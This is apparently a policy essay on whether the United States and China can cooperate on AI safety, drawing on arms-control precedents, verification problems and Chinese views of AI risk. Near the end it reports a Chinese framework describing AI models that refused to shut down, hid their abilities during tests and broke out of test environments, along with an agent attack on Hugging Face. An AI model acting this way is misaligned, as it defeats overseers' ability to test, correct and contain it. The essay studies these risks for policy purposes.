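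The pledge is a good precedent for promises about purpose, such as a promise to develop powerful models only for defence, but a worse one for promises about things outsiders can observe, such as building a large data centre. But a country may break a promise even when others can see it doing so. By November 2026 China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, which are just as easy to count. Stilwell similarly complains that the first Trump administration struck a deal on fentanyl that failed because of China.

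In 2023, a hotline call went unanswered after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could also go unanswered in a politically sensitive incident.

How far the balloon comparison holds depends on who needs the information. China was the accused party in 2023, and its defence minister had little to gain from answering the call. Chinese officials would have much the same reasons for silence if a Chinese AI agent were spreading through American hospital networks. But if the agent were American and the hospitals Chinese, they would badly want to know what it was and how to stop it. A hotline may therefore work best when the caller is at fault, and governments are often slow to make that kind of call.

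Some sceptics trace the problem to China's political system. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect American companies to obey an AI treaty because it would have the force of law, but expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that the Chinese side does not. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet arms control in the Cold War. McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on arms control policy with Russia, also calls China's record of complying with arms control poor, but does not say which commitments he means.

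*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, draws two warnings from history. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, but Japan left the system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a vast weapons programme.

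R Street attributes the failures of the naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention partly to the difficulty of verification. The naval treaty is the weaker example, because battleships are hard to hide and Japan left openly, with the two years' notice that the treaty required. R Street also says elsewhere that AI has no equivalent to naval tonnage. The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to the AI case, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union could do forbidden work in laboratories that looked ordinary from outside.

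MacCarthy and Schonander respond by taking up Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which neither country promises anything. Each adopts a safety practice because it wants to and tells the other what it has learned. If one stops, the other has lost little, which removes most of the danger of betrayal. But parallel action lacks the main benefit a treaty could add, which is getting a government to do something it would not have done alone.

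### A country that is behind will not accept limits

McGuire's central argument would hold even if China kept all its promises. In May 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI, a gap that Beijing believes it can close. A limit on development would preserve that gap, so China would give up its chance of parity in return for protection against dangers such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen. He thinks China's leaders worry less about those dangers than about falling further behind.

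He finds the same reasoning in Chinese military thought. Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that the Soviet Union's concessions to Washington contributed to its decline. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at Carnegie, similarly says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. Even Kimmel, who supports talks, agrees that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and he considers this the stronger parallel to AI.

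McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In his account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the 1962 crisis frightened them. Within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He overstates this somewhat, because both countries had already signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed inspections, although neither had much to lose there.

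McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds as the Cuban missile crisis did. Or it could tighten export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months, which he recommends. He believes that if China saw the gap widening and felt threatened by American systems, it would welcome even modest limits on them and accept limits on its own. He also expects that China would keep its word, for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

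This plan explains why a weaker China would want an agreement, but not why a United States two years ahead would still accept limits on itself.

Drexel had similarly suggested in 2023 that China's leaders might push for stricter international safety measures to hinder American development if export restrictions convinced them that they could not keep pace. By 2025 he also saw near-equality between the two countries as dangerous in itself, because he expected it to set off a race to the bottom on norms with an uncooperative China. He therefore wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as it could.

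Dodge and Hochberg start from the same gap but make the opposite prediction. They say that Beijing strongly prefers international arms control for AI, partly because it knows it is behind. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a country that is behind will like limits that slow the leader and dislike limits that hold it in second place. Whether it wants a treaty then depends on the terms and on whether it expects to have to obey them. But the accounts lead to different policies. If Beijing became eager for an agreement, McGuire could take this as a sign that pressure had worked, while Dodge and Hochberg would take it as a warning of a trap. A sceptic who uses both arguments needs to explain how to tell these cases apart.

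Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered Drexel by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while their relations were bad. His example is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against dangers from third parties, but the treaty did not limit either superpower's arsenal. China, a much weaker nuclear power at the time, did not join until 1992, which is roughly what McGuire would have predicted.

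McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, since a terrorist's biological weapon could be catastrophic for either. So his argument is strong against a cap on Chinese AI but much weaker against joint work to keep such capabilities from terrorists. Others think Washington already has the bargaining power he wants it to build. A column in Townhall (2026) argued that the 2024 talks produced nothing because the United States lacked leverage, and that it had that leverage by May 2026.

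### Civilian and military AI cannot be separated

A limit on civilian AI models would also limit what armed forces and spies can do, because the same model can serve both civilian and military purposes. A model that helps a bank find flaws in its own software can help an intelligence service find them too, and McGuire describes modern models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever created. A nuclear treaty, by contrast, can limit warheads without limiting power stations, because inspectors can tell them apart. Drexel adds that the same machine learning techniques are used in warfare, surveillance and genetics, so policy on one affects the others. Dodge and Hochberg, who believe that Beijing is investing in technology for ends that include an invasion of Taiwan, see this overlap as a reason to reject limits on American AI altogether.

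In the earlier diplomatic record, the 2015 cyber pledge comes closest to testing this argument. It was meant to separate theft for commercial gain from ordinary espionage, but the same hackers could do both with the same tools, and the distinction broke down. The suspended dialogues and the unanswered call have little bearing on the argument because Beijing broke off contact over politics in both cases.

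An article in The Diplomat (April 2024) proposed that the United States and China share standards for testing and evaluating AI, on the grounds that these mostly concern civilian users and that the two sides would speak more candidly if security were left out. This reasoning was more plausible before models such as Claude Mythos, because a test of whether a model can find unknown software flaws now also measures how useful it would be as a weapon.

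Stokes and Remler would put military AI first, calling it the most tractable subject because both governments want to avoid a war neither intended. They ask, for example, what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. Rules for such events govern what armed forces do, so nobody has to decide whether the underlying model is civilian or military.

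Drexel's "low" rating for conflict norms contradicts their view less than it seems to, because his category covers the ethics of autonomous weapons and the widening gap between strong and weak armies, and he puts AI in nuclear command under catastrophic risks. The record on military norms is also mixed. China joined the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but, according to China-US Focus, declined to sign the US-written political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Stokes and Remler count 54 other countries that support the American framework. China may have objected to the content, or only to signing a rival's text.

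### What the sceptics would still discuss

Few of these writers want to end contact. R Street wants the two governments to identify shared concerns and set up crisis channels without signing anything binding. The Heritage Foundation (2026) finds limited cooperation acceptable when it advances American interests. Drexel wants Washington to step up its diplomacy on military AI and nuclear command. He also wants it to step up diplomacy on AI safety, but more quietly, because he thinks talk of catastrophe alienates developing countries. He still expects little from Beijing. He thinks China's deficient safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk, and that spreading American AI around the world might reduce the danger more than a limited agreement would.

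McGuire also thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and could serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reported. He would keep export controls off the agenda. In autumn 2026 he judged that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

Kimmel calls several of the sceptics' criticisms fair but denies that they make thoughtful cooperation on safety hopeless. He would limit talks to dangers that threaten both countries, leaving export controls to the existing economic channels and having Washington prepare its own defences where agreement is impossible. His first meeting would look rather similar to McGuire's, but he expects more to follow from it. Kimmel thinks a working group could begin with easy exchanges of information and progress to real technical and political cooperation. McGuire thinks such exchanges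 can build relationships but will not change what Beijing wants. In his view, that would take a much larger American lead or a catastrophe.

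## The case for narrow cooperation between rivals

Many experts accept much of the sceptics' case, including the record of broken promises, but still expect some cooperation to work. They argue that the two governments can cooperate without trust or friendship if they share a danger and can work on it in a way that gives neither an advantage. For example, Washington benefits if Chinese models refuse to help a terrorist design a pathogen, even if it distrusts Beijing on everything else.

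### How the argument developed

In 2019 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, doubted that governments could control AI weapons as they had nuclear ones, because he expected countries to develop them in secret. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) quoted him as saying "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons".

Four years later, Kissinger called for talks in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. They drew on the Cold War, when the superpowers had found "islands of shared interests". Washington and Moscow both feared that nuclear weapons would spread to other states. Each also feared that a rogue group inside the other country would get hold of one, so they had reason to tell each other how they guarded their weapons.

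The superpowers also agreed on a few restraints while each was still trying to get ahead. They had an informal understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own people from fallout. These examples suggest that rivals can cooperate before either gives up on winning. But they don't refute McGuire, because the test ban came after the Cuban missile crisis, which he considers essential.

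In 2023 only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models, and Kissinger and Allison thought this gave the two countries a short time to act. They wanted Biden and Xi to meet privately and tell each other how they judged the dangers, what their governments were doing about catastrophic uses, and how they kept their companies from exporting risks. A group of scientists from both countries would prepare the next round of talks. Formal negotiations would come later, followed eventually by an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

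They rejected more drastic ideas, such as Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. In 1946 the United States proposed handing atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, but the Soviet Union refused.

Kissinger and Allison's article gives a better explanation of why the two countries should talk than of how they would control anything. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, raised another difficulty. Kissinger and Allison wanted Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while Washington was using its chip rules to keep advanced AI from China.

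Biden and Xi did agree in November 2023 to set up a channel on AI, and Graham Webster and Ryan Hass proposed an agenda for it two months later in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They worried that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse, so they chose a few specific problems:

- **Military use.** The two sides would work towards common expectations about how thoroughly to test AI systems before fielding them. They would also agree that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons.
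- **Data.** Experts would develop standards for sharing data on subjects such as climate and disease, perhaps with techniques that let a developer train a model on data without seeing it.
- **Labels.** Technical teams would try to make each country's methods for marking AI-generated content work with the other's.

Webster and Hass wanted to leave out export controls and China's domestic surveillance, because neither government would compromise on them. They chose topics largely by what the governments might achieve, so nothing on their list deals directly with terrorists who use AI to make weapons or with systems that escape human control.

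Advocates of narrow cooperation made judgments about what was feasible that held up well. Sheehan, who also favoured a commitment on nuclear weapons, said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that it was "not a huge sacrifice" but would be symbolically meaningful. Biden and Xi made such a commitment that November. Analysts had also told Axios that an early success could lead to joint safety exercises, but the official talks lapsed instead.

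### Chan's proposals and a Chinese version

By 2026 the argument had moved towards non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal networks. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue asked whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by such groups, and whether action by those two governments alone would be enough. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who wrote one of the essays, developed the idea in an interview that he and Hass gave before the May 2026 summit, published as *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Treasury officials had already signalled that Trump and Xi would discuss threats from non-state actors, though the scholars may not have been the ones who put the subject on the agenda.

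The first of Chan's three proposals was a set of non-binding guidelines for releasing advanced models, with common definitions of high-risk uses and safeguards to stop the models from helping with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. He wanted to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions.

These guidelines would work best for models that a company runs on its own computers. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source, so users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. Even if a Chinese company followed the guidelines exactly, an attacker could still strip out the safeguards. They call this an unsolved technical problem and suggest the two countries work on it together, without pressing China to stop releasing open models.

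Chan's second proposal was to share limited information about attempts to misuse AI, such as prompts, outputs, patterns of behaviour and types of attacker. Companies could then recognise methods already tried in the other country. A prompt that got dangerous instructions out of one model is a useful warning, but it may also work on another model. Singer would withhold the prompts that testers use to get such instructions. The two governments could share a description of the attack without the prompt's wording, which would be safer but less useful to the engineers who have to block it.

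The third proposal was an emergency hotline, which Chan thought could help the two sides work out who was behind an attack while it was still under way. The existing Defense Telephone Link would be a poor substitute, since *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on it require 48 hours' notice.

Chan said none of this required broad trust or compromising national interests, and he expected neither side to accept binding limits on its military AI. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published by Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy and Schonander endorsed his proposals. By July, however, they did not want the talks to aim even for shared norms. Common guidelines are close to norms, so supporters of narrow cooperation still disagree about how narrow it should be.

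Some Chinese scholars make a similar case. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, hopes the two countries can see themselves as "co-risk bearers" while still competing. He would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as assessing the risks of losing control of advanced systems or of terrorists using AI. On military matters, he would build on the nuclear statement rather than rush into substantive talks. Stokes and Remler, by contrast, consider military AI the most tractable subject. The two sides seem to differ on which topics are safe to discuss.

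Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, suggests an agenda based on the risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that many governments support. The categories are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. This agenda is much broader than Chan's. The centre also assumes that the two countries should cooperate, and considers where they should do so.

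### What happened with nuclear locks

The best-known example of rivals sharing safety technology is the permissive action link, which Imbrie and Kania cited in their plan for engagement. It is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to prevent a thief or rogue officer who gets hold of the weapon from using it.

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. Ding examined the episode in *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study of how countries transfer nuclear safety and security technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites his study for two reasons the sharing was possible. Both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

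An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, and a lock made this less likely without making the warhead more powerful. It mattered just as much that American engineers could explain the lock without describing their warheads, since sharing it might otherwise have done more harm than good. Because the Soviet Union received designs, it could build its own locks instead of putting American parts in its weapons.

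RAND adds a third condition, that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact. It finds that circumstances also tended to favour sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, but that the lack of earlier engagement hindered this. American policymakers also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness for use, which could increase the overall danger even though each weapon would be safer.

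RAND concludes that Washington should get to know Chinese AI experts now, because it may need them later. The meetings could be modest and need not involve sharing new technology. This is sensible advice, but three cases are weak support for a general rule. The Soviet case differed from the other two in several ways, including the size of the Soviet arsenal and the fear that followed the Cuban missile crisis, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier contacts contributed.

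In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and eager to learn. If RAND is right that a lack of engagement held back the sharing of locks, contact in civil fields evidently did not make up for it. In AI, too, years of meetings between university scientists may do little to prepare the officials who would have to discuss a military accident.

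Shared danger has not always kept official cooperation going. About ten years ago the United States and China jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Both governments presumably still want to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, but that common interest did not keep official engagement going.

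### Where AI differs from a nuclear lock

Many methods for making AI safer also make it more capable, whereas a nuclear lock is separate from the explosive. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow Communist Party ideology. Developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has also inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which would be particularly valuable to Chinese companies that can't buy enough advanced chips.

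One reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly agrees, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if progress at the top laboratories becomes much faster. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly therefore has less reason to worry about leaks and can justify sharing more.

The problem with Pakistan resembles one that Imbrie and Kania did not resolve: making AI more reliable may lead a rival to put it in weapons sooner. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster once given a seatbelt and brakes.

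AI also has no equivalent of the finished lock that Washington could offer in the 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues point out that models remain vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and that engineers cannot yet prove that a language model will behave as specified. Today Washington could offer only partial methods, and might have to reveal their weaknesses to explain them.

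AI risks are also harder to picture. Ding said in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that preventive work is difficult without a concrete scenario for an AI accident. In other industries, a severe loss of life has usually prompted new safety measures. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, formed after the Chernobyl disaster.

Kissinger and Allison acknowledge that AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development. Governments controlled both the nuclear weapons and the locks on them, but an American official can't simply hand over a method that belongs to a company. Civil industries may therefore be a better model for cooperation than the arms race.

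Ding studied China's strong safety record in aviation and nuclear power and found that much of the important cooperation took place through international industry associations. Companies privately reported accidents and compared their safety records, which they would have been less willing to do in public. This let them put pressure on the worst performers. In Chinese aviation, people were afraid of being punished for reporting mistakes, so the authorities increased the punishment for failing to report them. The US Federal Aviation Administration later pointed to China as a model when helping India.

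This is encouraging evidence that China can reach high safety standards with foreign help, even under a political system that many people expect to hide failures. But airlines have a strong reason to help one another, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. It is less clear that AI companies have such a reason, since American companies might gain customers if a Chinese competitor's model caused a disaster. Ding presents the importance of a shared reputation as an early hypothesis, and AI would be a hard test of it.

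### Which research is safer to share

American and Chinese researchers already work together a great deal. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although Americans write most of their papers in the field without foreign co-authors. The practical question for governments is which kinds of joint work are safe enough to support.

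Bucknall and colleagues ask what could go wrong in four areas of research. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. It might help the rival more than oneself, or expose secrets about other technology. It might also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They rate each area on each risk:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
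|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols seem to be the safest area for cooperation. They include rules for what a company should do when a model passes a danger threshold, or a common definition of an "AI incident". Writing them mostly involves organising existing knowledge, so the people involved have little to leak. The main risk is political, because countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

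RAND also prefers these less technical subjects and thinks the United States could learn from discussing them. As of January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. American policymakers had discussed the idea but did not know how best to carry it out. An exchange on incident reporting would give Washington practical information while giving Beijing very little it could use to build better models.

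Evaluations are riskier. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need specialist knowledge about biological weapons. They also use "elicitation" techniques, which get the best possible performance out of a model. One early technique, telling the model to think step by step, greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products.

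This makes it hard for the narrow case to meet both of its conditions, a common danger and a subject that gives neither side an advantage. Kimmel would begin with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange testing methods for similar dangers. The shared interest is strongest on these threats, since neither country wants terrorists to have such weapons. But they are also the threats on which testers know the most that they can't safely share.

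To reduce the problem, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the two countries could share the general software that runs tests while keeping the questions secret. The countries could also study whether tests are reliable, for example by checking whether a model has already seen the questions in training, and compare systems for monitoring models after release. An American team would learn less from this work than from a joint test for biological weapons, but it would also reveal much less.

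The ratings are the judgments of 22 authors, who did not measure how often such leaks happen. None of them lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. A Chinese official who imagined American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might rate verification as much more dangerous than they do. The study deals only with risks and leaves the benefits for later work. Protocols may be the safest subject partly because they change the least.

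Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and based their recommended division of work on the common ground they found. Comparing documents is a good way to find topics that neither side would immediately reject, but it cannot show how much either would give up to cooperate on them.

### Why limits are harder than exchanges

The United States loses some time if a Chinese delegation says nothing useful at a meeting on testing, but it could lose its lead if both countries agree to stop training more powerful models and China secretly continues. Such a limit is therefore worth accepting only if each side can catch the other cheating early enough to respond.

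Suppose that the two governments agreed not to use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, and to test every large model for dangerous abilities. Each would have to check several things:

1. Where the other's large data centres are, and which chips they contain.
2. How much computing power each training run used.
3. Whether the developer trained the model in the way it claims, including on the data it declared.
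4. Whether the reported safety tests were really done on that model, and whether the results are accurate.

Kissinger and Allison contrast nuclear weapons, which were physical objects that inspectors could count, with AI, whose essence they call "conceptual". They overstate the contrast a little, since they also say that the most advanced models require enormous computing capacity, and chips and buildings can be counted. But the same data centre can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so counting the chips does not show what they are being used for. A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken as researchers learned to train better models with fewer chips. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) says a complete ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available.

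Every check also reveals other information, as when an inspector who counts chips sees a data centre's defences against intruders. A device that records what a chip is doing may require detailed knowledge of the chip's design. If the two countries develop the device together, one of them might hide a flaw in it that lets that country cheat. Bucknall and colleagues propose making the device's design public and paying people to find flaws in it. They also mention devices that work without knowledge of the chip's design, and spot checks on chip shipments. Most of this technology is still at an early stage.

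The Open Skies Treaty shows how countries can limit what an inspection reveals. Observation flights could carry only approved sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. An equivalent for AI might report the total computing power used in a training run and nothing about the model. The ratings in the table suggest that the two countries could research such a system together at fairly low risk. Letting the other side install it in a working data centre would be a much larger decision.

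The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons avoided all these problems. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither government made its policy depend on the other's, so neither needed to check on the other. Turning the statement into a detailed rule would be much harder. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants experts to work out which steps in the process are dangerous. But he also thinks these systems are too sensitive for much openness in the near future.

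Even a limit that inspectors can check may not last. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, cites the United States' withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and Russia's suspension of its participation in New START, which limits long-range weapons, in 2023.

### Whether small steps can lead to larger ones

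The main objection to narrow cooperation is that the feasible steps may be too small to matter. Governments accept these steps because they require them to give up almost nothing, as Sheehan said of the nuclear statement. A hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong, and an exchange of best practices does not stop either country from building a system it can't control. Leaders might even use a small agreement as an excuse to do nothing more.

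A step that demands little of either country can still matter a great deal, so the objection is too strong if it treats all such steps as minor. A lock on a nuclear weapon cost little compared with the weapon, and it would have been very valuable if it prevented a single launch. A shared warning about a new method of attack could be similarly valuable. But this argument applies better to terrorism and accidents than to racing. If the danger is that both countries are developing AI too fast to make it safe, at least one of them has to slow down, and steps that demand little won't achieve that.

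Supporters reply that small steps build the capacity for larger ones. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum that draws on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They find that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. They want the channels in place before a crisis. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) expresses the hope that a regular working group might also help revive deadlocked international efforts.

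The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. Beijing suspended them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and although they later resumed, they were unavailable when the two militaries had particular reason to talk. An AI forum on the same model would probably help most with routine misunderstandings.

Supporters also disagree about how soon to ask for more. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next stage and would postpone it. Waiting makes an early breakdown less likely, but Kissinger and Allison warned that AI is advancing too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took.

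Nuclear testing provides the best evidence that technical cooperation can lead to limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, largely because the United States doubted it could check Soviet compliance. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control.

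The experiment gave both governments a way to check a limit they had already accepted. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limit for AI development, so joint research on verification could remove one reason for refusing one. It would not remove the reason McGuire gives, which is that China does not want to be held in second place.

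## Does Beijing take severe AI risks seriously?

Narrow cooperation depends on both governments fearing some of the same dangers. McGuire thinks Beijing fears them less than it fears falling behind. Up to 2020, outsiders could test such a claim against little more than scholars' remarks. They now have far more evidence, but its quality varies. A scientist can sign an open letter, or a ministry can add a paragraph on catastrophe to a document, without giving anything up or upsetting anyone. A rule that makes a Chinese company delay a model is much better evidence of what Beijing cares about, because it costs the company money and slows the country in its contest with the United States.

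### Warnings from Chinese scientists

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that some of China's leading computer scientists began to discuss catastrophic risks in public around 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper about systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He and his co-authors expected this to end in catastrophe unless someone developed countermeasures. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, spoke about the dangers more often and more urgently after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

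In October 2023 Yao co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Western pioneers of AI, warning of mass deaths and possible human extinction. Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave a similar warning to the UN Security Council. His speech appears in MIRI's collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute, wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations.

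The International Dialogues on AI Safety gave these scientists a regular place to meet Western colleagues. Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists signed the joint statement from the first meeting in 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants named red lines for developers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions two of them: systems that copy themselves without human help and systems that deceive regulators.

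The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's top AI start-ups. At the Seoul AI summit that May, Zhipu also became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. Zhang's signature is better evidence than a professor's because he has products he could hold back, though neither document is legally binding.

Ding had left open how much influence such people have. Sheehan argues that senior academics often have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than in American policy, because they fill the government's advisory bodies and because company executives are less able to shape public debate. But the scientists do not all agree. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Gao, whose paper had warned of catastrophe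 three years earlier, described human-level AI as a distant possibility.

Concordia AI has tried to measure the change. Two of its staff explained in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that its reports respond to the claim, which spread after ChatGPT's launch, that China does not care about AI risks or is unlikely to act on them. The first two reports, from October 2023 and May 2024, cover Chinese domestic policy, diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion and company practice.

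Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI appeared over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI's latest annual report, cited in Thorbecke's column in Jewish World Review. China now has more people who could test a dangerous model, but the paper counts are weaker evidence of official concern, since professors can publish on safety without any government decision. Sheehan found in 2024 that university groups did much of the work and that leading Chinese companies, unlike their American counterparts, published relatively little.

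### What party and state documents add

Chinese leaders have long said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thought they mostly meant this in terms of national security and Chinese control over the technology. The first hint of another concern came in September 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee called for AI to remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 included the same principle, giving it the top leadership's backing.

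China signed the Bletchley Declaration a few weeks later. Sheehan regarded this as significant but not conclusive, because the declaration required nothing of its signatories and Beijing also had a diplomatic reason to sign, as Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making.

Sheehan found better evidence in the decision of the July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years at which Communist Party leaders set economic and social policy. In it, the party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word *anquan* could mean either safety or security here, so he looked at the surrounding text. The clause follows passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in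 mind, not politically sensitive chatbot answers.

He was less sure which threats the party had in mind. In an official explainer, the party mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not the extreme dangers that worry AI safety researchers. A later article in the *People's Daily* came closer, with a call for research into the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models.

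Officials have since become more specific about loss of control. In 2024, a national AI safety framework drafted under China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 update added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

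China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. It treats some of the danger as having already happened, describing models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities once they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The last example resembles an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, two months before the framework came out. The committee also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself and for research into common rules on catastrophic risks.

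In the same document, the committee says innovation comes first. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. An official can therefore sincerely say that Beijing takes AI safety seriously and partly mean the risk from American sanctions.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's article of 13 September raises the same difficulty. He called for much stronger AI security, but he described the threat as American models attacking China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears its rival's AI may respond by building its own faster. Other officials have worried about AI in general. Wang Lihong of the internet regulator said on 1 September that advanced models might escape test environments and attack outside systems, according to The Standard's version of the same Reuters report (2026).

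### How similar the two countries' documents are

Siddiqui and colleagues compared Chinese and American policy more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, most from 2023 or later. They took the government texts from a policy database and Concordia AI's 2023 report, and added white papers and technical reports from leading companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

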